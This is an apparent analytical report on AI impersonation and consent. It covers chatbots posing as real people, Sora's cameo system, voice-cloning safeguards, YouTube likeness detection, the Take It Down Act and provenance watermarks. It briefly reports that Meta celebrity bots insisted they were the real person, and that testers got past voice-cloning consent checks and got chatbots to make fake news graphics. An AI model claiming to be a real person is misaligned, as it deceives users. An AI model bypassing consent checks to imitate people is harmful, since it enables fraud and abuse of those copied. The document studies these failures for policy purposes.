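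Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general demanded on 16 January that xAI stop, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. In May, EU negotiators agreed on a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent. The ban puts a duty on the company as well as on its users.

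### Chatbots that speak as a real person

A chatbot can also imitate someone without generating a face or voice. In October 2024, Drew Crecente discovered a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users design characters to talk to, that used the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer. A former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. Character.AI removed the bot after the family complained, so its removal depended on relatives noticing it.

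Meta had a similar problem in 2025 with flirtatious bots that posed as Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities. Users had made many of them, and a Meta employee had made some. Meta allowed celebrity characters if the maker labelled them as parody, but some of the bots had no label. The bots also often insisted that they were the real person, and a parody label does little good if the bot contradicts it.

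The law protects people less from imitation by text-only chatbots than from imitation in video. The NO FAKES Act defines a digital replica as an imitation of a voice or visual likeness, so it doesn't cover these chatbots. Jennifer Crecente's yearbook photograph was real, so it would not count as a replica either. Publicity statutes protect names, but mostly in advertising and on goods.

Text alone can impersonate someone convincingly. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises a July 2026 study that used real questions and answers from *Question Time*, a British television debate programme, to test how well language models could impersonate its guests. People often took the imitations for authentic. An invented quotation also lacks the visual flaws, such as strange hands or stiff lips, that can make people suspicious of a fake image or video.

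A model shouldn't refuse every request to "answer as Abraham Lincoln". A pupil who asks for this knows that Lincoln is not replying, and someone who asks for a senator's views on tax in the style of a pirate knows that the senator is not replying. The risk is greater when the words will reach people who did not ask for an imitation. If a user wants a statement in the senator's name to send to voters, the model should refuse or clearly label it as fiction. Any bot that plays a living person should say that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks.

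Private people need a stricter rule than public figures. A user could paste in years of messages from a former partner and ask the model to keep talking as that person. This deceives nobody, and the user may be lonely, but it uses the former partner's private messages to create conversations that person never agreed to. A model could reasonably help the user rehearse one difficult conversation, as a friend or therapist might, but refuse sexual role-play as an identifiable person.

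### Four requests

A developer could base its refusals on how realistic a picture is, whether it is sexual or degrading, whether the user means to deceive, and whether the person is a private individual. These criteria can conflict. The developer can roughly judge realism and sexual content from the picture, but it has to guess the user's purpose and often who the person is.

| Request | Realistic? | Sexual or degrading? | Deceptive? | Private person? | Best response |
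|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo-like picture of a finance minister with head in hands, for a news story | Yes | No | Perhaps not intentionally | No | Offer a drawing |
| A cartoon of a president asleep on a mountain of unread briefing papers | No | Mildly | No | No | Allow |
| A video of a famous actor recommending headphones | Yes | No | Yes, unless the actor agreed | No | Refuse without proof of consent |
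| A classmate's photograph, edited to make them look heavier | Yes | Yes, in this setting | Perhaps not | Yes | Refuse |

The editor who wants an image of the finance minister probably doesn't intend to fool anyone. But readers expect a photograph beside a news story to show something that happened, and the minister may not have looked the way the image shows. A drawing would illustrate the story just as well. The case for refusal is much stronger if the user also asks for a broadcaster's logo. The German newsroom CORRECTIV got ChatGPT and Gemini to make fake news graphics in 2026, while Meta AI refused, according to Notebookcheck. That July, a fake report apparently made with ChatGPT spread a false claim of a Russian link to an attack on a Berlin parade. It imitated the style of *Tagesschau*, Germany's best-known television news programme.

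The cartoon of the president is rightly insulting, so a rule against degrading pictures has to give public figures less protection from ridicule than private people. Sexual images of either need separate treatment. Realistic satire is harder to judge. The Atlantic's reporter also made a convincing picture of Trump filming a make-up tutorial, which most people would recognise as a joke after a moment's thought. An equally realistic picture of him collapsing at a summit could move financial markets before anyone checked it. A model therefore has to consider both whether an image looks like a photograph and whether viewers would believe the event. It will sometimes misjudge what viewers would believe, because real politicians can behave absurdly.

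A request for a video of an actor endorsing headphones is recognisable as a problem from its wording, because an endorsement is a claim about what the actor thinks. OpenAI's *Ad tools terms* forbid advertisers from using an unauthorised replica or falsely suggesting an endorsement. Some advertisers will have the actor's agreement, so a developer needs a way to check it. Others will hide their purpose by requesting a picture of the actor holding a plain box, then adding the brand name in another program. A developer can prevent this only by requiring consent for any realistic picture of the actor, which would also block some harmless fan pictures.

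The classmate's photograph is the hardest to judge from the words alone. Jang gave "make this person heavier" as an example of a request that ChatGPT had been wrong to refuse, because the refusal implied that being heavy was offensive. That is a fair point about people editing their own pictures, but a student can use the same edit to bully a classmate. Asking the user whose picture it is may not settle the question, since a bully can lie.

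If a face may belong to a child, the model should refuse edits that change the body, even if the user says the picture is of themselves. The model will sometimes mistake a young-looking adult for a child, but that adult can use an ordinary photo editor or do without the picture, while a child has no easy remedy once classmates are passing round a humiliating fake.

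## Do consent mechanisms work?

A developer that refuses to make realistic videos of an actor without consent needs a way to find out whether the actor agreed. For the invented headphone advertisement, that involves five tasks:

1. Prove who is asking. The email granting permission may come from the actor's agent or from someone at the headphone company.
2. Record what the actor agreed to, such as one fifteen-second video that will run in Europe for six months.
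3. Enforce those terms each time someone generates a video, even if a user has already reworded the request a hundred times.
4. Let the actor withdraw permission.
5. Deal with copies that people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere.

A system can do one of these well and still fail the actor on the others. OpenAI's video model Sora 2 is a useful case because the company made some attempt at all five and its problems became public within three weeks.

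### How Sora's cameos worked

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an invitation-only app for making and sharing short videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company did not support making videos of public figures from text, and it restricted uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. It meant to block videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, later renamed "characters".

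To enrol, a user recorded a short video of themselves speaking. According to *How does the cameo feature work in Sora 2*, an explainer from the software company Zilliz, Sora used the recording to model the person's face, voice and expressions and to check that the likeness belonged to the person enrolling. Such a recording is much better evidence of consent than a photograph, which anyone can copy from a social media page.

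The user then chose who could put them in videos. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists the options for a later version that also covered pets and invented characters: only the user, people the user approved, mutual followers, or everyone. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that users could revoke access at any time, and could see, delete or report any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft. Access to drafts was an improvement because people are usually the last to find out that their likeness has been copied.

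The system was weaker at recording what people had agreed to. Its main setting controlled who could use a likeness, but not for what purpose. Users could add preferences, such as always wearing a fedora, and by March 2026 they could turn on stricter limits on embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance. But an actor could not use these settings to license, for example, one headphone advertisement for six months.

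Reviewing drafts also works only if there are few enough to review. Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, describes how the boxer and influencer Jake Paul let the public use his cameo. Videos of him behaving absurdly drew more than a billion views in six days. Paul jokingly threatened to sue the people posting them, then announced that he was an investor in OpenAI, so he had a business interest in the attention. An ordinary person who chose the "everyone" setting could face as many videos and gain nothing from them.

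### Bryan Cranston had not opted in

Soon after the launch, videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, appeared. Some showed him with Michael Jackson or Ronald McDonald, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open AI to crack down on deepfakes after backlash in Hollywood* (2025). Cranston complained to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and three organisations representing talent agents issued a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In it, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails. The statement also stressed that OpenAI's policy had required people to opt in from the start.

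The policy was sound, but OpenAI had failed to enforce it. The statement does not explain how users made the videos, but nothing in it suggests that anyone enrolled by pretending to be Cranston. More likely, the model had learned his face and voice from its training data and the filters missed some requests, in which case a stricter identity check at enrolment would not have prevented the videos.

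Any opt-in system has to recognise people who never enrolled, but it has no recording of them to compare. A developer can build a reference for a film star from public pictures, but it cannot do this for every schoolteacher, so the only reliable way to protect private people is to reject photographs of anyone who has not enrolled. OpenAI's restriction on uploads at launch therefore probably did more to protect private people than its filters for public figures did.

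OpenAI's published tests don't show how often the opt-in rule failed. The company ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model without the usual refusals. Its filters blocked 98.4% of the forbidden sexual videos that used someone's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the acceptable ones. But the results have no category for an inoffensive video of a person who hadn't agreed to appear, such as Cranston standing beside Ronald McDonald. The joint statement gives no figures for the strengthened guardrails either.

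The union wanted an opt-in system because an opt-out system, such as ChatGPT's opt-out list, puts the work on the person copied. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*.

### From a recording to a promise

In March 2026 OpenAI relaxed the restriction on photographs. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, users could now turn pictures of family and friends into videos after stating that the people shown had consented. OpenAI placed stricter limits on these videos than on those made with characters, and stricter limits still on videos of children and people who looked young.

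| Task | Sora character | Uploaded photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Prove who is asking | The person records video and voice | The uploader's word |
| Record what they agreed to | Who may use the likeness, plus some preferences | Only a general statement that they agreed |
| Enforce it at each generation | Permission settings and content filters | Stricter content filters |
| Allow withdrawal | The person can revoke access | OpenAI described no such control for the person shown |
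| Deal with existing copies | The person can see and delete videos in Sora | Watermarks on shared videos, and a way to report them |

The change had a reasonable purpose. A grandmother may happily let someone animate a picture of her blowing out birthday candles, but she is unlikely to install an app and record her face for it. It also made sense for OpenAI to allow fewer kinds of video when it had weaker evidence of consent. But content filters screen for sex, violence and fraud, so they would probably allow a video of a former partner smiling across a restaurant table, even if that person strongly objected to it.

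A developer learns very little by asking users to tick a box confirming that they have permission, because honest and dishonest users give the same answer. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who upload a photograph have permission. If all 100 tick the box, the developer still cannot tell which five lack it. The box helps only if it makes some of the five give up or prompts a careless user to ask for permission first.

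A consent warning has some legal value. Many laws on digital replicas require the defendant to have known that the use was unauthorised, and a user who has just read the warning will find it harder to plead ignorance. The warning also gives the company a clear ground for closing the account. Both help after the harm has happened, and the person whose photograph was used still has to discover the video.

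Observers had little time to see how the new rule worked. On 24 March, the day after the date on OpenAI's safety page, the company announced that it was closing Sora (AP, 2026). The app and website closed on 26 April, and developers' access was due to end on 24 September. The reported reasons were financial, so the closure is not evidence that the consent system failed. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) put the running costs at about $1 million a day, and OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate its computing power elsewhere. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, wrote that Sora seemed to use a massive amount of computing power without enough financial return.

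Sora's closure ended the controls that the system provided. People could no longer use the app to see which videos included them, and videos already posted on other sites stayed there. OpenAI also planned to delete users' data permanently after the final deadlines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. Deletion protects the privacy of people who had recorded their faces and voices, but it may make it harder for someone who finds a fake of themselves a year later to learn who made it. A company that closes such a product could delete the recordings that people made to enrol and keep a limited record for tracing videos after complaints.

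### What voice cloning companies check

Voice cloning companies have relied on attestations for longer. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, published a study of six companies that offered free or low-cost voice cloning. It chose them to represent a range of safeguards. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each company's service, using publicly available audio.

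Cloning a voice without the speaker's consent proved easy with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement that the user had the right to clone it. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript let customers open an account with just a name, an email address or both, so they would have had little information for tracing a customer if someone reported a fraudulent clone.

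Descript and Resemble AI had stronger checks. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, and Resemble AI required the user to record audio live for a first clone. Neither check was foolproof. The researchers got past Resemble AI's, but the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). This mixed result probably explains why published counts of failures differ. NBC Miami reported that five of the six companies had easily bypassed safeguards, while Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four had failed to take basic steps.

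Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study was small and that some companies did not answer the researchers' questions. The study shows what a customer could do but does not measure how many customers clone voices without permission. The small sample matters less for the main finding, because one successful attempt shows that a company did not check for consent.

A spoken statement is better evidence of consent than a ticked box because an impostor needs a recording of particular words. The company can also compare the voice in the statement with the voice in the sample. Resemble AI's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed (2024), told the Senate that its customers had to record a consent line in the same voice they wanted to clone. However, cloning technology can imitate the voice being checked. As clones improve, a voice alone becomes weaker proof that its owner is present,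 and companies will need to combine it with other evidence, such as an identity document or confirmation through an account the person already controls.

There is less evidence on what the six companies require now, and the most detailed concerns Speechify. On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the company. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, describes two safeguards, a script for the speaker to read and a tick box. It alleges that the script does not work as a check. The students say they cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had not licensed his, and made a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeat the message from the 2024 New Hampshire robocall.

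No regulator has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the script may be worse than the tick box alone, because people who see it will assume that Speechify is checking something. The complaint calls this deceptive. Speechify also offers licensed versions of Snoop Dogg's and Gwyneth Paltrow's voices, so it evidently can get consent directly, but for everyone else it relies on customers to confirm that they have consent.

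According to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*, ElevenLabs replied to the 2025 study by listing its safeguards: customer screening, a spoken test called a voice captcha, and a "No-Go" system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. But Consumer Reports had only had to tick a box to clone an employee's voice on ElevenLabs, so the captcha evidently did not cover every kind of clone. A block list of public figures also does not protect an employee, or a grandchild whose voice a fraudster wants to use on the phone.

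In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo and other companies to ask whether they required live recordings and how they verified that a speaker had consented (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at non-consensual cloning it had detected, how many of those it caught before the user got a clone, and how often its blocks on public figures succeeded. Companies should publish these figures routinely, because the number of accounts they ban doesn't show what share of abuse they catch.

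### Consent by contract

Film studios have less trouble verifying identity because they know which actor they have hired. Their contracts mainly have to specify what the actor agrees to and what the studio will pay.

SAG-AFTRA made digital replicas a central issue in its 2023 strike. The union said the studios had proposed scanning background actors for one day's pay and then using the scans forever, which the studios denied. For replicas made with an actor's participation, such as by scanning the actor on set, the agreement that ended the strike required the actor's consent to a "reasonably specific" description of the intended use. It didn't require this consent if the scene stayed substantially as the actor had performed it.

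For new scenes in the same production, the studio had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. If a replica replaced three days' work by an actor who earned $1,200 a day, the studio owed $3,600. It could still save on travel and sets, but not on the actor's wage. To use the replica in a different production, the studio had to get specific consent again and negotiate pay separately.

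The agreement had a different rule for replicas that a studio built from existing material without the actor taking part. The studio had to get consent and bargain over the price, but the agreement set no minimum. Studios also didn't need consent for uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire and some biographical drama.

These terms were much more precise than Sora's permission settings, and a union could help enforce them. But they bound only the companies that had signed the agreement, not other producers or strangers using a video model.

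Even a very specific contract may not reflect a free choice. Some actors who opposed the 2023 deal objected that a studio could make consent to a replica a condition of getting the part. A star can refuse and still be hired, but an actor with two lines probably can't, and may never learn that refusing lost them the job. California's AB 2602 does not remove that pressure, because it targets only vague clauses.

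Open-ended permission is also a problem because it can end up covering performances the actor never imagined when signing. Consent should expire, so that the company has to ask again once the technology and the price have changed. A contract could also require payment for each use and let the actor refuse particular subjects, such as political advertising.

Withdrawing consent is hardest when a company has used someone's voice to train a general model. A company can delete a clone of one actor fairly easily, but removing what a general model learned from that actor's recordings may require retraining it without them, which is expensive. In October 2024 SAG-AFTRA signed an agreement with Ethovox, a company run by voice actors that was building such a model. According to SAG-AFTRA, the agreement allows performers to take part knowing they will be "protected and compensated fairly". An actor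 who joins such a project should know in advance whether, if they withdraw, the company will retrain the model or only leave their voice out of the next one.

### Could a registry handle permissions?

Negotiating every replica separately would be slow, and most developers of video tools have no direct contact with the people their users want to depict. A licensing registry could store each person's terms in one place. For example, an actor might license their likeness for headphone advertisements in Europe until June. When a user requested a video of that actor, the developer's software would check the request against those terms and either generate the video or refuse.

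Parts of such a system exist. The talent agency CAA has a vault that stores scans of its clients' faces and bodies and recordings of their voices. In November 2025 ElevenLabs opened a marketplace where companies can ask to license famous voices, including Michael Caine's. Rosenberg reports that Sam Altman announced plans to make money from Sora's cameos. These services suit people who have something to sell and want to be found. Since most people want to be left alone and shouldn't have to join a registry to say so, a missing entry has to count as a refusal.

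Checking a photograph against one named person produces far fewer false matches than searching a whole registry. Suppose a face recogniser wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. If the user names the person, the software makes one comparison and has a 0.01% chance of wrongly accepting a stranger's picture. If the user gives no name and the registry holds a million people, the software makes a million comparisons and produces about 100 false matches on average. A registry therefore works best when the user has to name the person and then prove permission.

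A large collection of faces and voices would also attract thieves, and a person cannot change their face after a leak the way they can change a password. A registry could reduce this risk by storing only contact details and terms, and leaving the recordings with the person or their agent. Such a registry would do little to help recognise uploaded faces, but an honest advertiser could still use it to find out whom to ask for permission. YouTube's enrolment system needs a person's face because it searches for copies that users have already uploaded.

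### Who can consent for the dead?

Sora required living people to opt in before users could depict them, but it let users depict dead celebrities and historical figures by default. Some users made videos in which Martin Luther King Jr. altered his "I Have a Dream" speech. After King's estate complained about "disrespectful depictions", OpenAI paused videos of him in October 2025. It also announced that representatives of other dead people could ask to opt them out. Rosenberg objects that this rule leaves estates to search the internet for fakes after the damage has happened.

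AI-generated videos of the comedian Robin Williams also circulated. Michigan Public reported that his daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending them to her and called them "horrible slop". If Williams's representatives had submitted an opt-out form, it would have stopped new videos in Sora, but it could not have stopped strangers from sending her existing ones.

There are good reasons not to apply the rule for living people unchanged to the dead. Nobody can ask Abraham Lincoln for consent, and a history teacher should not need to trace his heirs before animating one of his speeches. Heirs may also want to suppress criticism. If a segregationist governor's family could veto every depiction of him, a film-maker might be unable to recreate what he did to people like Martin Luther King Jr. Labelled history, satire and criticism should therefore not need an estate's approval, and laws that protect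 a person's likeness after death generally make exceptions for them.

Advertisements and new performances are different, because the heirs are selling something that the dead person might have refused to do. The legal owner of the rights may not be the person who knew the deceased best, and relatives can disagree. The director of *Roadrunner*, a film that used an AI version of Anthony Bourdain's voice, said he had checked with Bourdain's literary executor and his widow, Ottavia Busia, who was estranged from him. Busia then publicly denied telling the director that Bourdain would have been "cool with that". A developer that receives a letter from one relative has no good way to settle such a dispute, so it should refuse new commercial uses until the family or a court settles it.

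A person's own instructions are better evidence of their wishes than any relative's guess. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, restricted the commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death and left the rights to a charitable foundation. Few people plan so carefully, but a consent system could make it much easier by asking people when they enrol what should happen to their likeness after they die. If they don't answer, their permission should end at death. Under the 2023 studio agreement, by contrast, an actor's consent continued after death unless the actor had said otherwise.

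## Can platforms find and remove unauthorised copies?

Once someone posts a fake, the platform is usually the last company that can limit the damage. It has to find the fake among a huge number of ordinary videos and then decide whether to remove it. YouTube, which Google owns, has built a tool called likeness detection to search for such fakes.

### From a selfie to a decision

Suppose the actor in the invented headphone advertisement wants to find fakes on YouTube. A help page by YouTube describes the process:

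1. The actor agrees to a biometric search, uploads a government ID and records a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days.
2. YouTube uses the selfie video, and any images of the actor's face from the actor's own uploads, to make a template. Like an identity embedding, this represents the face mathematically.
3. The system checks each newly uploaded video once for the faces of enrolled people. It does not search older videos.
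4. Possible matches go into a private list. For each one, the actor can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright complaint if the video reuses the actor's own footage, or archive the match, which leaves the video online.
5. If the actor requests removal on privacy grounds, the uploader can delete the video or trim or blur it. YouTube then reviews whatever is still online.

To qualify for removal, a video must show a realistic altered or synthetic version of the person. Under its privacy guidelines, YouTube also considers whether the video tells viewers that it is synthetic, whether it is parody or satire, and whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product. The headphone advertisement should therefore be an easy case for removal. The drawing of the actor as a shop mannequin would not qualify, because it isn't realistic.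 A realistic satire might or might not be removed, and YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* states that "detection does not guarantee removal".

Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, it wasn't made or altered with AI, or the person doesn't appear in it. YouTube has not disclosed how many disputes succeed or whether a human reviews every one. A claim does not put a strike on the uploader's channel. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), labelling the video as AI-generated is not a defence, although a label is a factor under the privacy guidelines.

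YouTube announced the project with the talent agency CAA in December 2024 and named its first testers, including the YouTuber MrBeast, the following April. In October 2025 it began opening the tool to creators who earn money through its Partner Program. A pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists followed in March 2026. Entertainers joined in April, and YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) says they don't need a channel to use it. In May the company started opening it to everyone aged 18 or over, and Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) notes that YouTube counts almost any adult user as a "creator" here. The tool is still experimental and unavailable in some countries. It also excludes children, who have to find and report fakes of themselves by hand.

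### Does the tool recognise voices?

On 4 December 2026 YouTube began rolling out a tool that looks for AI imitations of participating artists' singing (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Artists can then ask YouTube to remove an imitation or choose to leave it up.

Reports conflict on whether YouTube's likeness detection can find cloned speaking voices. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, described voice in September as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, which could mean that it only helps to confirm a face match. Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, described voice detection as still to come. A voice actor like Paul Lehrman therefore shouldn't rely on the tool to find a clone narrating someone else's video. But YouTube's privacy rules cover synthetic content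 that sounds like a person, so a voice actor who finds a clone can still report it.

*YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reported the same day that YouTube is also excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its music subscription payouts. This makes cloned singers less profitable without anyone having to recognise the voice. It probably won't affect a song that people wrote and played if only the singer is fake.

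### Why most matches can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false matches when copies are rare. In an invented example, users upload one million videos, of which 100 contain an unauthorised copy of an enrolled person. The detector finds 99% of the copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other videos:

$$\text{true matches}=100\times 0.99=99$$

$$\text{false matches}=999{,}900\times 0.001\approx 1{,}000$$

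$$\text{share of matches that are copies}=\frac{99}{99+1{,}000}\approx 9\%$$

Only about one in eleven flagged videos is a copy, because ordinary videos outnumber copies by about 10,000 to one. If 10,000 of the million videos were copies, the same detector would produce 9,900 true matches and 990 false ones, so 91% of its matches would be correct. An advertised accuracy of 99% therefore gives little information about how many of a detector's matches are correct.

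Engineers can make the detector stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of ordinary videos but found 90% of copies, it would produce 90 true matches and about 100 false ones. The list of flagged videos would be much shorter, but the detector would miss ten copies instead of one.

In the original example, a platform that automatically blocked every match would take down about 1,000 innocent videos to stop 99 copies. Asking the enrolled people to check the matches is much safer. Checking all 1,099 matches at ten seconds each would take about three hours, divided among everyone enrolled.

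The enrolled person also knows things that software can't detect. According to YouTube's help page, results may include real footage, such as a clip that another channel has copied from the person's own video. The face in such a clip really is theirs, so a better face recogniser would still list it. Software could try to judge whether the clip is synthetic, but the actor knows whether they ever recorded a headphone advertisement and whether they agreed to a replica.

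### Why are there so few removal requests?

Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, said in March 2026 that the number of removal requests was "very small". According to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), he explained that most matches are "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026) applied "very small" to actual removals, but Hanif was describing requests, some of which YouTube may reject.

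Hanif could be right. Some matches are real footage, and a creator whose income depends on attention may welcome a fan's AI video. But almost everyone using the tool at that point was a creator, and other people may have less reason to welcome a fake. A schoolteacher gains nothing from a popular one, and a politician may lose votes because of it.

Few requests could also mean that people aren't using the tool. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool finds 10,000 matches and people request 50 removals. If they looked at 9,000 of the matches, they objected to about 0.6% of them, and Hanif's explanation is plausible. If they looked at only 300, they objected to 17%. At that rate, the 10,000 matches would include almost 1,700 unwanted videos. The real figure might be lower, since people may open the most alarming matches first, but it would still be far more than 50.

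Different data would support each explanation:

| Possible reason for few requests | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Most matches are harmless | People open most of their matches and choose to leave them up |
| People don't use the tool | Few eligible people enrol, or most matches stay unopened |
| People expect YouTube to refuse | Users say in surveys that they left unwanted fakes unreported, and YouTube rejects many requests |
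| The tool misses copies | It fails to find test videos, or many people report fakes by hand that it didn't list |

*YouTube's New Tool Lets Politicians Hunt Down AI Deepfakes of Themselves* (Small, 2026) reports that YouTube's deepfake detection tool launched for 4 million creators, but that figure counts everyone who was eligible, whether or not they enrolled. YouTube should publish enrolment, the share of matches that people open, and the share of removal requests it grants, with real footage counted separately. It must already have much of this information. Until it publishes these figures, the low number of removal requests is weak evidence that fakes are rarely a problem.

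### What enrolment costs

Some people don't sign up because they don't want to give YouTube their ID. One creator quoted in Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) was "100% on board, up until the ID upload". Another would have been keener if YouTube had a better record of acting on reports.

The ID check is meant to stop people such as stalkers from enrolling someone else's face and receiving a list of new videos in which that person appears. But because of it, someone worried about losing control of their face has to give a large company a scan of it, together with their legal name. YouTube keeps the selfie video, name and template for up to three years after the person last signs in, or until they turn the feature off. It also stores information from the ID in the person's Google payments profile, which they have to delete separately.

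In December 2025, experts told CNBC that Google's policy let it train AI models on this biometric data. YouTube replied that Google had never done so, according to CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025). YouTube said it would review the sign-up form's wording but keep the underlying policy. On its help page, it now promises not to train Google's generative models on the data without the person's consent. People can separately tick an optional box that lets YouTube use their face and voice templates to improve likeness detection. These are meaningful limits, but enrolled people have to trust YouTube to keep them.

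Detection also intrudes on people who never enrolled. To find the actor, the system has to scan every face in a new video, including children's faces. YouTube says it discards the data at once if a face doesn't match an enrolled person, and that it cannot identify anyone else. That is much less intrusive than a permanent database of everybody, but it still scans people in the background without their consent.

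Enrolment makes most sense for someone like the actor, whose face is already in many public videos and whose agent can check the matches. It makes less sense for a creator who works under a pseudonym and would have to reveal a legal name, or for a private person who may never appear in a fake on YouTube. Enrolment also does not help with copies on other sites.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

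Victims of sexual deepfakes have a stronger right to removal in the US, and they can use it without enrolling their faces. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also remove copies of the reported image, according to the official notice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

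A removal request is fairly simple. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* asks for a signature, enough information to find the image, a short good-faith statement that the person did not consent to publication, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. That is better than pleading with a website for weeks, but two days is still a long time for a student at school, and the law cannot remove the picture from classmates' phones.

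The victim also has to find the image first. Once they have, they can use StopNCII.org, a free service that computes a digital fingerprint of a picture on the victim's own device. It shares the fingerprint with participating companies, which can look for the same picture without receiving it from the victim. This is far more private than submitting a face scan, but the fingerprint won't match a new fake of the same person.

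The Act protects platforms from liability if they remove, in good faith, an image that turns out to be lawful. It has no counter-notice procedure, which even the NO FAKES Act would provide. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to remove doubtful images, and people could abuse the process to take down a lawful adult performance or a news photograph of a nude protest. A penalty for knowingly false requests would help. Even so, a strict deadline is easier to justify here than for political satire, because delay can do the victim lasting harm and far fewer lawful posts are at risk.

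Much of the visible enforcement has been against the people and sites that publish the images. James Strahler received 15 years in prison in the first sentencing under the Take It Down Act (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His crimes also involved real sexual images and threats of violence against many victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for posting one deepfake. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*).

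The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the 48-hour rule. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, the month the rule took effect. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) describes a site where victims can report platforms that miss the deadline. The number of complaints wouldn't show how well the rule works, since many victims may not know about the site. The FTC could learn more by requiring large platforms to report how many valid requests they receive and what share they meet on time.

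The Act covers only intimate images. It wouldn't help the actor with the headphone advertisement or a student whose classmates posted an edited picture to mock their weight. People in those situations still depend on a platform's rules or on the laws of their state or country.

### What a file can reveal about its origin

Platforms can also look for provenance signals, which are metadata or invisible watermarks that mark a file as AI-generated. These could help YouTube tell real clips from synthetic ones, but they don't identify the person shown.

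The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a group of technology and media companies that maintains a standard for signed metadata. When a video model that supports the standard makes the headphone advertisement, the software writes a record that may include the tool's name, the date and the fact that AI generated the video. It adds a fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can later check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint, which won't match the original if someone has altered the video.

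The signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed it, but not that everything in it is true. For example, a camera could correctly sign a new photograph of a computer screen displaying a fake. Metadata is also easy to lose, because a screen recording creates a new file without it and some websites remove it from uploads.

SynthID, Google's watermark, is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound itself. The generator makes tiny changes that people don't notice but a matching detector can recognise, often after someone compresses or crops the file. In December 2025 Google added a tool to Gemini that lets users check videos for the watermark, according to PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists* (2026).

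A positive result is good evidence that a tool using SynthID made or edited at least part of the file. It doesn't show that the whole scene is fake, since someone may have used AI only to brighten a genuine photograph. A negative result is much weaker evidence that AI wasn't used, because the file may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the watermark. People who make fakes by running an open model on their own computers can usually leave out both the metadata and the watermark, so these signals work best when people aren't trying to hide their use of AI.

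If an uploader disputes a likeness claim by saying the video isn't AI-made, a watermark could quickly prove them wrong. It wouldn't help if the uploader says the actor consented. Suppose the headphone company licenses the actor's replica and makes a video, and a scammer uses the same model to make an almost identical one. Both files will carry the same watermark, and their metadata may differ only in the time of creation. Only the company has the actor's permission, but the generator has no record of that agreement.

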